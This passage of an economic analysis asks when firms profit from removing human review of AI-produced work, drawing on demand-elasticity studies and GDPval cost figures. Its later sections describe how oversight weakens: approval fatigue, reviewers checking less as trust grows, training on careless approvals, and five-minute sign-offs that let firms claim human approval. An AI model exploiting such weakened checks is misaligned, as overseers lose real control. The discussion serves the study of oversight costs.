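A developer that sells a more reliable model to the firms in an industry is like Arrow's outside inventor, and its charge for each use works like a royalty. Suppose the model would save each firm in the Cournot duopoly 30 per unit, and no other developer offers anything similar. If the developer charges 30 per unit, the firms' unit costs remain at 100 and both are just willing to use the model. Oversight disappears, but neither firm gains an advantage over the other. The price stays at 116.7, and the developer earns 1,000 a year.

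A flat annual fee, by contrast, does not add to unit cost, so both firms' unit costs fall to 70 and the price falls to 96.7. If its rival has the model, a firm earns 711 with it and 44 without it, so the developer can charge each firm up to 667 and earn 1,333 in total.

The flat fee is better for the developer in this small example, but Sen and Tauman find that royalties usually earn more in industries with many firms, and that an innovator using only royalties does best by licensing to every firm. Flat fees lead to lower prices but may spread the innovation to fewer firms. In a large industry, combining a flat fee with a royalty gives a similar result to royalties alone, because the best combination includes a royalty and keeps the price at or above the old unit cost.

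Sandrini (2020), in *Innovation, Competition, and Incomplete Adoption of a Superior Technology*, argues that an innovator might instead offer discounted royalties to only some of the firms. These licensees would then have lower costs than the other firms and could force them out. If five firms in the running example each paid half of their saving in royalties, the remaining firms would stop producing once the saving reached 20. Sandrini concludes that when competition is intense, even a tiny innovation can have drastic effects, meaning that firms without the innovation leave the market.

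His case for selective licensing under royalties is weaker. He compares discounted licences for a few firms with full-price licences for all firms, but the innovator would earn more by offering everyone the discount. This fits Sen and Tauman's finding that royalties lead to full adoption. A developer that charges by usage would therefore have little reason to limit its sales to a few firms, unless it planned to compete with its own customers.

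Competition between developers would reduce these charges, which would lower the user firms' costs and pass more of the saving to their customers. A user firm could make a drastic innovation out of a purchased model only if it had exclusive access, at a charge low enough to leave it with more than the required saving.

### What an incumbent gains by dropping oversight

A monopolist that keeps oversight has a unit cost of 100, charges 125, sells 25 units and earns 625 a year. Arrow compared the gain to a monopolist with the gain to an inventor in a competitive industry, where no firm earns anything above cost before the invention. The next table compares these gains for the running example. The last column is for a monopolist that would lose the market if a new competitor obtained the saving first.

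| Saving | Firm in a competitive industry | Secure monopolist | Monopolist facing an entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 275 | 900 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 975 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,875 | 2,500 |
| 60 | 3,025 | 2,400 | 3,025 |

With a saving of 30, the monopolist's profit rises from 625 to 1,600, a gain of 975, while a firm in the competitive industry goes from zero profit to 1,500. With a drastic saving of 60, both would earn 3,025, but the monopolist would gain only 2,400 because it was already earning 625. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it already had.

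Arrow also showed that the ratio of the competitive gain to the monopolist's gain is greatest for very small innovations. In this market, the ratio for a tiny saving is almost exactly 2, because the competitive industry sells 50 units and the monopolist sells 25. A secure monopolist therefore has relatively little to gain from small reductions in oversight, and might keep its reviewers for years after competitive firms dismiss theirs.

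The comparison assumes that the firm in the competitive industry can take the whole market and keep others from copying. If it could serve only its existing customers, say 5 units a year, a saving of 30 per unit would earn it 150, far less than the monopolist's 975. Gilbert finds moderate empirical support for the idea that large firms profit more from new processes because they apply the saving to more output. Firms will often be unable to license a decision to drop oversight or stop rivals from copying it, so this advantage of size could easily outweigh the replacement effect.

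A monopolist also behaves differently if someone else might get the saving first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modelled this in 1982 as a contest for a patent, which the highest bidder always wins. With a saving of 30 and price competition, an entrant that wins earns 1,500 and the incumbent earns nothing. If the incumbent wins, it keeps its monopoly and earns 1,600, so it can outbid the entrant by up to 100. The incumbent can bid more because winning lets it avoid competition, which would reduce the industry's total profit.

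With a saving of 10, the incumbent could pay up to 900 and the entrant only 500. With a saving of 60, the incumbent's advantage disappears. Either firm would earn 3,025 if it won, because the old method no longer limits the price. Pre-emption, as economists call the incumbent's strategy, is therefore most valuable for savings below Arrow's threshold.

Pre-emption works only if the incumbent can buy something the entrant needs. The incumbent could sign an exclusive contract with the developer of a more reliable model, or acquire the developer, but this would be pointless if the entrant could achieve the same saving with another model. Gilbert lists other conditions, including that the incumbent has no competitors using the old method and that the entrant cannot bargain with the incumbent after winning. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* adds that in economic models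 of pre-emption where the leader is certain to succeed, an arbitrarily small advantage is enough to keep rivals out, though few real contests are so predictable.

*Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum 1983), a reply to Gilbert and Newbery, drops the assumption of certainty. As Gilbert describes Reinganum's model, spending more on research makes a discovery more likely at any moment but never guarantees it. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds, so succeeding sooner itself would end that profit sooner. If the innovation is drastic, the incumbent spends less than the challenger.

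In a simplified version with one round of research, let p be the chance that the entrant will succeed if the incumbent does not. Without the innovation, the incumbent can expect to earn 625 × (1 − p), so its gain from a saving of 60 is 3,025 minus that amount. This is less than the entrant's gain of 3,025 unless the entrant is certain to succeed. With a saving of 30, the incumbent gains more than the entrant only if p exceeds 84%, and with a saving of 10, only if p exceeds 36%.

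An incumbent that earns good profits while keeping oversight thus has more reason to move first on small savings and to delay on drastic ones. Gilbert reports that with plausible numbers, the incumbent can invest in a non-drastic innovation at more than twice the entrant's rate. But the pattern isn't universal. He also cites a result by John Vickers that in an industry with several incumbents, an outsider will outbid them for a small enough saving, because no single incumbent has a monopoly to protect.

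*Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2012) gives another reason why a monopolist might delay. Firms often have to reduce output temporarily while they introduce a new technology, and the cost is the profit on the sales they lose or postpone. In the running example, a monopolist that stopped production for three months would lose about 156. A saving of 10 would take nearly seven months to earn that back. A competitive firm that sells at cost would lose almost nothing by stopping.

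Dismissing reviewers seems less disruptive than replacing machinery, because the AI system already does the work. A careful firm might avoid any interruption by keeping its reviewers while it releases a growing share of its output unchecked. It would pay for both the system and the reviewers during that time, but this cost would depend little on whether the firm had a monopoly. The greater disruption could come later, if the system proved unreliable and the firm had to hold back output while it hired and trained reviewers again. A monopolist would have more profit at stake during that interruption than a firm in a competitive market, so it would have more reason to wait for good evidence before it stopped checking.

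## Demand studies and where the threshold lies

Short-run studies suggest that the elasticity of market demand is below one for AI model use and for ride-hailing in large US cities. At that level, no saving on oversight could be drastic. A three-month experiment in Cairo found a much larger response to ride-hailing prices, and a saving of somewhere between 20% and 45% of unit cost might be drastic there. The evidence on legal, accounting and customer-support work is mostly indirect.

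### Separating demand from supply

Ordinary records of prices and sales rarely show how customers respond to price alone, because events that bring in more customers also tend to raise prices. For example, Reshef and Slattery (2024) report in *Legal Services in Historical Perspective* that between 1970 and 1990, the share of US private-sector workers employed in legal services more than doubled, while their pay relative to other workers almost doubled. They attribute both changes to new legislation and regulation, which increased the need for lawyers. Someone who treated these figures as a demand curve would wrongly conclude that people buy more legal work when it costs more.

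A usable study therefore needs a price change that had nothing to do with demand, such as a random discount, a rounding rule or a new tax.

### One firm's elasticity and the market's

The most common mistake in applying Arrow's test is to use the elasticity of demand facing a single firm instead of the market elasticity. Suppose ten firms of equal size sell the same kind of report, and a firm that raises its price by 1% on its own loses 5% of its sales. Four-fifths of the lost customers go to the other nine firms, and the rest stop buying. If all ten firms raise their prices by 1%, each gains as many customers from its rivals as it loses to them, so its sales fall by only 1%. Using the firm's elasticity of 5 would put the required saving at 20%, but the market elasticity is 1, so no saving is large enough to make the innovation drastic.

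For firms of equal size, the relation is

ε = ε_firm × (1 − D),

where D is the share of a firm's lost sales that goes to its rivals. If D were 60% in the example, the market elasticity would be 2 and the required saving 50%.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI developers, treats market shares and total demand separately. In its model, each developer's share depends on how its price and model quality compare with those of other developers. If every developer adds the same amount to its price, the shares do not change. A study of market shares alone therefore cannot show how total sales would respond.

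### AI model use

Developers usually charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied token sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. Several companies may host the same open-source model at different prices. Comparing those hosts keeps model quality constant, so price differences are less likely to reflect differences in demand.

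Each of the 32,539 observations is the number of tokens of one model that a host supplied on one day. A simple comparison across models gives an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raises it to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5.

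The first figure is too low because better models tend to cost more and sell more. The same problem affects *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. The cheaper models were often worse, so this correlation is weak evidence of how use of a given model would change if its price fell.

An elasticity of 1.11 would require a saving of 90%, but 1.11 is the elasticity for one host, and the market elasticity must be smaller. By the formula above, the market elasticity is below one if more than 10% of a host's lost sales go to competitors, or more than 35% at the top of the range. More than 20 companies host some of these models, so the true proportion is probably much higher. Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the market elasticity is substantially smaller than their estimates.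 Part of the response they measured may not come from customers, because OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts.

Demirer and colleagues asked whether cheaper AI would raise total spending on it (the Jevons paradox). That happens only if the elasticity of demand exceeds one, which is also when a drastic innovation becomes possible. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes, rather than estimates, that demand for running AI models will become this elastic, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Even if that is correct, at an elasticity of 1.2 an innovation would have to cut costs by 83% to be drastic.

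Price cuts in summer 2026 produced a larger response. On July 27, OpenRouter began offering 50% off two new OpenAI models, Luna and Terra. Three days later, OpenAI cut its own price by about 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Together, the cuts lowered what customers paid by 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose to 13.8 times its earlier level for Luna and 5.6 times for Terra. If elasticity were the same at every price, these increases would imply an elasticity of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

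Neither figure is a market elasticity, and both probably include growth that had nothing to do with price. The models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discounts began. After OpenRouter's discount ended and each model's price doubled, the models' combined daily use averaged 38% more than during the discount. Some customers may also have moved purchases from OpenAI's own service to OpenRouter.

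OpenRouter adds that about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other developers, but those developers may not have lost business. Suppose customers had been using 100 tokens, 0.7 of them from Luna and Terra. If that 0.7 grew to 8.4 and use of all other models stayed the same, the two models' share would rise to 7.8%, as it did on OpenRouter, and every other developer's share would fall.

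Releases of new models also show that D varies between products. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that some models mainly attract new users while others take users from existing models. In the later data from Demirer and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced its predecessor almost token for token, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without immediately reducing the use of other models.

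OpenRouter also accounts for just under 1% of all spending on running AI models, as estimated by Nagle and Yue in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). Its customers can change models easily, so they may be more sensitive to price than a company with a long contract. Even so, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens* (October 2026) took its elasticities from Demirer and colleagues.

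### Ride-hailing

Uber raises its fares when requests outnumber available drivers, so high prices usually coincide with high demand. To isolate the effect of price, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, used the way Uber rounds its prices. Uber's software calculates an exact multiple of the ordinary fare and rounds it before showing it to customers, so 1.249 becomes 1.2 and 1.251 becomes 1.3. Market conditions are almost identical in the two cases, but the second price is 8.3% higher. Ride requests were about 3% lower at the higher price, which gives an elasticity of 0.36.

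Cohen and colleagues applied the method to about 48 million app sessions for UberX, Uber's main service, in New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2015. They also adjusted for waiting times, which were about eight seconds shorter just above each step. The overall elasticity was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.02. It was 0.33 in Los Angeles and 0.66 during the day on weekends.

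These figures include people who switched to taxis or another app, so the short-run elasticity of the whole ride-hailing market should be lower still. But the figures cover only people who had already opened the Uber app, so they exclude anyone who stopped considering Uber after a month of high fares.

Uber's pricing suggests that the long-run response is larger. With an elasticity below one, Uber could have earned more immediately by raising fares. It may have kept them low because it expected riders to respond more over months than over minutes.

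Taxes can provide a better measure of market demand because they raise every company's price at once. *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion* (2022) found that a tax in Chicago significantly reduced total ride-hailing, especially for short trips. But demand could fall significantly whether its elasticity is above or below one.

In *The Demand for Mobility*, Christensen and Osman (2023) tested much larger and longer price changes in Cairo. They randomly assigned 1,373 Uber riders to pay the ordinary fare, 25% less or 50% less for three months. Riders averaged 1.5 trips a week at the ordinary fare, 3.3 with the smaller discount and 5.2 with the larger one. The elasticity of trips was 4.4 for men and 5.1 for women. At those elasticities, an innovation would have to cut costs by 20–23% to be drastic.

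These figures are again for one company, but its rivals may have lost little. Passengers who switched from buses or private cars are new customers for ride-hailing, so the market elasticity would be smaller than Uber's only if riders switched from other ride-hailing apps, chiefly Careem. Riders with the 50% discount travelled about 61 kilometres a week more by Uber and about 101 kilometres more by all means of transport. Because total travel rose by more than Uber travel, this suggests little switching from Careem, although the estimates of total travel are imprecise. If half of the extra trips came from Careem, the market elasticity would be about 2.2 to 2.6 and the required saving 39% to 45%.

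Christensen and Osman also measured how total travel responded to the average cost of travelling, which Uber's 50% discount lowered by 13.7%. The elasticity was 3.6. For the smaller discount it was 1.8, but the increase in travel was not statistically significant.

Cairo differs from the US cities in ways that could explain part of the gap. Its public transport is poor, and many women in the study considered buses unsafe, so cheap rides were a bigger improvement on the alternatives. Uber also discounted fares for only a few of its riders. If everyone in the city paid half price, the extra traffic would slow journeys, and riders would increase their travel by less.

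### Legal, accounting and customer-support work

Some of the elasticities measured for legal work describe only the demand facing single firms. Schroeter, Smith and Cox (1987), in *Advertising and Competition in Routine Legal Service Markets*, used attorneys' fees and advertising in 17 US metropolitan areas to study how advertising affected these elasticities. Their results for three routine services supported the view that advertising increases competition. Advertising can help clients find a cheaper lawyer without changing how many people need one, so a high elasticity for a firm is weak evidence that market demand is elastic.

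The State Bar of California's *2024 Legal Market Landscape Report* (2024) repeats an earlier finding that a growing share of US consumers go without legal services rather than pay higher prices. Some of these people would presumably buy a cheaper service, and their demand elasticity could be well above one. Organisations, which the report treats as a separate part of the market, may respond quite differently.

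Customer support is an input to other businesses, so demand for it depends on how much those businesses sell. Suppose support makes up 3% of an online shop's costs, and the elasticity of demand in the shop's market is 2. If the price of support falls by 10%, the shop's costs fall by 0.3%. If the shop passes this saving on to customers, its sales rise by 0.6%. It then needs 0.6% more support, so the elasticity of demand for support is only 0.06.

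The general formula for an input is

ε_input = kη + (1 − k)σ,

where k is the input's share of the buyer's costs and η is the elasticity of demand for the buyer's product. The last term, σ, measures how readily the buyer uses more of the input in place of others as it gets cheaper. In the example, σ would have to be at least 0.97 to bring the elasticity of demand for support up to one. That could happen if many shops were about to replace their own support staff with a purchased AI service.

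Demand for legally required accounting work probably also has an elasticity below one, because a company does not file more sets of annual accounts when they cost less. Demand for optional work, such as financial advice for small businesses or custom software, could respond much more to price. Cheaper programming may lead a business to start projects it would otherwise have rejected, but the studies of token sales do not measure demand for the finished programs.

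This distinction also limits what we can infer from the token studies about firms that use AI to provide a service. If tokens make up 10% of the cost of an AI-prepared tax return and the elasticity of demand for returns is 5, the elasticity of demand for tokens is only 0.5 when σ is zero. No saving would be drastic for a company selling tokens in that market, but a tax firm's saving would be drastic if it cut the cost of a return by at least 20%.

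### Thresholds by market

The next table converts each estimate into a required saving, 1/ε.

| Service and study | What the elasticity describes | Estimate | Required saving at that figure | Likely position of the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models (Demirer and colleagues) | One host of one model, day to day | 1.11 (range about 0.7–1.5) | 90% (65% at the top of the range) | Below one in the short run, so no saving is enough |
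| US ride-hailing (Cohen and colleagues) | UberX, immediate response | 0.55 (0.33 in Los Angeles) | No saving is enough | Lower still in the short run |
| Cairo ride-hailing (Christensen and Osman) | Uber trips over three months | 4.4–5.1 | 20–23% | Perhaps 20–45% |
| All travel in Cairo (Christensen and Osman) | Total distance, relative to the average cost of travel | 1.8 and 3.6 | 55% and 28% | Same figures, but the first is very imprecise |
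| Legal, accounting and customer support | No market estimate | – | – | Probably below one for required documents and support; possibly above one for individuals' legal work |

### Slow responses and large price cuts

Customers often need time to respond to a lower price. In Cairo, Uber use among riders with the 50% discount kept growing for the first three to five weeks, so an experiment lasting a few days would have underestimated the effect. Demirer and colleagues expect a similar delay among businesses, which have to decide whether to use AI at all before they decide how much to buy.

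Long-run growth in AI use can't stand in for a long-run price elasticity, because it reflects better models and wider knowledge of them as well as lower prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. But customers moved to better models as they appeared, and the average price they paid per token stayed roughly constant.

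Studies also measure elasticity at the price customers actually pay, which may be higher than rivals' unit cost, c. In the linear market used earlier, where sales stop at a price of 150, the elasticity is 4 at a price of 120 and 2 at a price of 100, which is rivals' unit cost. A researcher who measured it at 120 would calculate a required saving of 25%, when the correct figure is 50%. This error is most likely where sellers have high profit margins.

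Removing oversight might also lower costs by far more than the price changes in most studies. Uber's pricing rule can raise the ordinary fare but never reduce it, so the US data don't measure demand at half price. As in the tax-return market, a saving could be drastic despite an elasticity of 0.55 at today's fare if a much lower price attracted enough new customers.

The Cairo experiment did include large fare cuts, but the threshold it implies depends on the shape of the demand curve. Dividing the percentage increase in trips by the percentage discount gives an elasticity of almost 5, which is correct at the ordinary fare if demand is linear. If the elasticity were the same at every price, the result for the 50% discount would imply an elasticity of only 1.8 and a required saving of 56%. The average numbers of trips at the three fares lie close to a straight line, which favours linear demand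 and therefore the lower threshold.

Comparing profits directly avoids having to choose a curve. Set both the ordinary fare and rivals' unit cost at 100. A firm with unit cost c′ earns more from these riders at a fare of 75 than at 100 if

3.3(75 − c′) > 1.5(100 − c′),

which requires c′ to be below about 54. A saving of 46% would therefore be enough to make a fare of 75 more profitable than the ordinary fare, whatever demand is like between the two, and a smaller saving could justify a smaller cut. The calculation uses demand for Uber alone, so the saving would have to be larger if many of the extra trips came from Careem.

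## Timed tests of checking AI work

In OpenAI's 2025 test of AI on office work, human review made up about 99% of the cost of producing and checking a piece of AI work. That share fell to 28% when the total included the cost of experts redoing work that fell short. Newer models fall short less often, which would raise the 28% to about 61% if review still takes as long. How much a firm could save by removing review also depends on how carefully its people check, and careful checking is hard to keep up.

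### The GDPval test

The figures come from *GDPval*, in which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into test tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable (the finished work), such as a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and the cost figures refer to those.

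Experts from the same occupation then ranked unlabelled deliverables from AI models and people. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because some models had recognisable styles, such as frequent use of dashes.

The professionals reported how long the tasks took them, and other experts checked those reports. The tasks took 404 minutes on average, which cost $361 at the median wage for each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of review from the time experts spent grading, which averaged 109 minutes, or $86.

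Before any review, OpenAI's GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional, which implies that the model cost about $0.76 per task. Its win rate was 39%, which appears to include draws. Patwardhan and colleagues define a win as a deliverable that the grader thought better than the human one, but the news site CoinGeek reported that GPT-5 won or drew 38.8% of tasks.

### Two measures of the oversight share

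Producing a deliverable with GPT-5 and checking it costs $86.76, and review is 99% of that. But some of the work fails the check, and somebody then has to do it again. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected cost when an expert redoes every deliverable that loses to the human version:

model cost + review cost + (1 − win rate) × cost of human work

= $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307.

This is only 1.18 times cheaper than having a professional do the whole task. Review now makes up 28% of the cost, and redoing the work makes up the other 72%. Redoing the work does not count as oversight, because the expert is doing the task rather than checking it.

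If removing review added no losses, it would be drastic at any market elasticity above about 1.01 using the 99% share, or above 3.6 using the 28% share. The lower share assumes that substandard work is still redone after review ends, perhaps because customers send it back. If customers sent nothing back, the firm's cost would drop from $307 to $0.76, and whether the change was drastic would depend almost entirely on how much less customers would pay for unchecked work.

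Review's share of the cost also depends on how good the work has to be. When other experts re-rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to human work, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and 23% favored the model's version. Most of the rest were for work that was acceptable but weaker than the human version. A firm that redid only the unusable deliverables would redo about 18% of the total. It would spend $151 per deliverable, 57% of it on review.

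A firm could also ask the model to try again instead of giving the task to a person. If every attempt had the same 39% chance of success, the firm would need 2.6 attempts on average to get an acceptable deliverable, and would have to review each one. The total cost would be about $222, and review would again be 99% of it.

### Newer models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5, won or tied on 84.9% of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. At GPT-5.5's rate, with the same costs for review and human work, the expected cost of redoing work would fall from $220 to $55 per deliverable. Review would then make up 61% of the $141 total. A better model can therefore raise oversight's share of the total cost, because less work has to be redone while the cost of review stays the same.

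| Case | Model | Review | Redoing | Total | Oversight share | Elasticity needed if there are no added losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, nothing redone | $0.76 | $86 | $0 | $87 | 99% | Above 1.01 |
| GPT-5, every loss redone | $0.76 | $86 | $220 | $307 | 28% | Above 3.6 |
| GPT-5, only unusable work redone | $0.76 | $86 | $64 | $151 | 57% | Above 1.8 |
| 84.9% win rate, every loss redone | $0.76 | $86 | $55 | $141 | 61% | Above 1.6 |

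The last row keeps GPT-5's running cost, but a somewhat more expensive model would make little difference. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on the 220 published tasks. Its results imply that GLM 5.2, the model whose work was worth the most, cost about $1.92 per task. Using that figure instead lowers the share by less than one percentage point.

OpenAI's later announcements do not update the win rate against professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gives Elo ratings, which rank models against one another, for a variant called GDPval-AA v2. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 corresponds to winning about 81% of direct comparisons. The launch results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, do not include GDPval. The win rate against professionals has probably risen since April, which would also raise the oversight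 share if reviewers take the same time.

### The loss from unchecked work

Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of catastrophic mistakes out of their calculation, but their ratings allow a rough estimate of how often such mistakes occur. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 failed on 61% of tasks, so about 1.8% of all its deliverables fell into this category.

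Dropping an $86 review saves a firm $8,600 per hundred deliverables. If reviewers would have caught every catastrophe, dropping review also lets 1.8 through, and the firm breaks even when each one costs it roughly $4,700. If reviewers would have caught only half, the break-even loss per catastrophe doubles to about $9,400.

Arrow's test leaves less room for losses. With an elasticity of 5 and a unit cost of $307, the firm must save more than $61 net per deliverable, so added losses must stay below about $25 per deliverable, or about $1,300 per catastrophe. A mistaken diagnosis could cost a firm far more than that, and an insulted customer might cost it less, so an average over 44 occupations is a poor guide to any single market.

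That estimate also ignores work that is bad but not dangerous, which made up about 16% of deliverables. If each one that escaped review cost the firm $100 on top of the cost of redoing it, the added loss would be $16 per deliverable, most of the $25 allowance.

GPT-5.5's lower failure rate would help. If 3% of its failures were also catastrophic, catastrophes would occur in 0.45% of deliverables, and the break-even loss would be about $19,000 per catastrophe. But its remaining failures could be milder or more serious than GPT-5's.

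Review also wastes some money because reviewers reject good work. Experts in the study agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons. If the model's version was actually better in 23% of the cases it lost, then about $51 of the $220 spent on redoing work was unnecessary. A firm that dropped review and redid only the work customers complained about might avoid much of this waste.

### How long review really takes

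The $86 review cost is the weakest number in these calculations, because nobody timed a real review. As Lijo notes, Patwardhan and colleagues used grading time instead and assumed that review catches every failure. A firm's reviewer reads one deliverable and decides whether to release it, which could be quicker than comparing two or more, as a grader does. But a reviewer who has to answer for mistakes may trace every figure to its source, which could take much longer. Median wages probably also understate what experienced professionals earn, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

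The tests' other limitations affect the cost of the work itself. The tasks are self-contained, need only a computer and come with unusually full instructions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length. The 404-minute figure is based on the professionals' own reports. Another table in the paper gives a higher average of 9.5 hours and $398 per task, and using $398 would lower the 28% share to 26%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reviewing human work, although firms often review that too.

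Review took 27% as long as doing the task, but the proportion may be much higher in some kinds of work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about delegating research to AI agents, argues that checking can take nearly as much thought as doing the work. Judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data, for example, requires the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. If review cost 90% as much as the human work, a deliverable from GPT-5 would cost $546 after review and redoing, more than the $361 the firm would pay a professional to do the work without the model.

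Even when review takes only 109 minutes, it limits how much time the model can save. Lijo calculates that if every output is reviewed, GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times faster, however good its outputs were. With the failed outputs redone, GPT-5 actually made the work only 1.12 times faster.

In a more recent study by Zeinali and colleagues, experts who used AI took about 23% less time to complete the whole job than experts who did not, counting the time they spent writing instructions, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The GDPval calculation for GPT-5 implies a reduction of about 11%. Zeinali and colleagues do not separate review from the experts' other work, so the share of time spent on oversight cannot be calculated from the 23% figure.

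Their study does suggest that the experts improved the result. GLM 5.2 working alone matched or beat experts without AI about twice as often as it matched or beat experts with AI. A firm that removed the person would therefore save the wage but lose some quality. However, an AI model judged the quality, and it agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons.

### How carefully people check

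Review time should fall as AI systems improve, because reviewers have less reason to search for errors they know are rare. Lijo's model of checking predicts that it will fall slowly. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate shortens the optimal checking time by about 2.3 times the average time needed to find a defect. The fall in GDPval failures from 61% to 15% would shorten it by 1.4 times that average.

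If a defect took half an hour to find, review time would fall from 109 minutes to about 67, and its cost from $86 to $53. At GPT-5.5's win rate, the oversight share would then fall from 61% to 49%.

In the same model, reviewers respond to a better AI system's lower error rate by checking less. This saves time, but the proportion of defective deliverables that get past them stays the same at first. It starts to fall only when the system becomes so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

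Reviewers who trust the system too much can lose more time to missed defects than they save. Lijo considers a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are, when finding a defect takes five minutes on average and missing one causes ten hours of work. This reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but the extra defects turn that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

Lijo tested the prediction by having an AI reviewer check short briefs that another AI system had drafted from company filings. Each brief contained nine figures. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. Lijo cautions that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

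There is also some evidence from people. Lijo describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants worked with or without an AI model. On a task the researchers chose because the model handled it badly, the consultants with AI finished sooner but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or seen little reason to check because mistakes in an experiment had no consequences for them. Lijo thinks the published data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

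The second explanation has some support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programming agents, describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A firm can therefore change how well its reviewers check by changing their incentives and tools, even with the same number of people.

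### How supervising agents affects the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Part of the problem arises within a single session. After enough routine requests for permission to continue, the person stops paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view.

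Other effects build up over months or years. Reviewers who no longer do the work get out of practice, and new staff may never learn the skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial control, which she called an irony of automation. As an automated system becomes more capable, its operators become less prepared for the rare occasions when they have to step in.

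Poor supervision may then affect the AI system. Developers often use people's approvals as training data. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour such outputs, and later reviewers will find mistakes harder to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early signs of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Much of the other evidence comes from users' own accounts or from older forms of automation. It makes the decline plausible but gives no estimate of how many more errors a tired reviewer misses, which a firm would need to calculate its added loss.

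One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a document is easier than following a long plan while an agent carries it out. They also argue that better tools can help but will not solve the problem, because tools cannot prevent fatigue after a long session and explanations from an AI system sometimes increase misplaced trust.

A further objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with people's intentions that they no longer need supervision. The added loss from dropping oversight would then approach zero. Mitchell and colleagues think such reliability has not been demonstrated, and they doubt that training on user preferences can produce it while users prefer agreeable and confident answers.

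### The cost of nominal and effective checks

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose all take paid time. Reviewers would take regular breaks, rotate between tasks and sometimes do the underlying work without AI to stay in practice. They might record their own view before seeing the system's answer. A second person would review the most consequential actions, and the firm would plant errors in the work to test whether reviewers notice them.

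Suppose a firm using a model with GPT-5.5's win rate adopts several of these measures. It gives reviewers ten minutes' rest every hour and half a day of unaided practice every week. Planted errors add 5% to their workload, and a second person checks one deliverable in ten. An $86 review then costs about $132, and the oversight share rises from 61% to 70%. A time sheet covering only the first review of each deliverable would still show $86. The extra costs grow with the number of reviewers, so they belong in unit cost.

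At the other extreme, a person might spend five minutes looking over each deliverable before approving it, which costs about $4 at the GDPval wage. If customers sent back failed work and the firm had to redo it, this sign-off would be 7% of unit cost, and removing it could be drastic only at a demand elasticity above 15. Removing it would also add little loss, since such a quick look catches few mistakes.

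A firm that replaces an $86 review with a $4 sign-off has already made 95% of the possible saving on review and already bears most of the extra errors, but it can still tell customers that a person approves everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly says that a human approval step does not guarantee careful review in software teams whose agents write large amounts of code. The person may see too little of the work, see it too late or have no authority to stop it.

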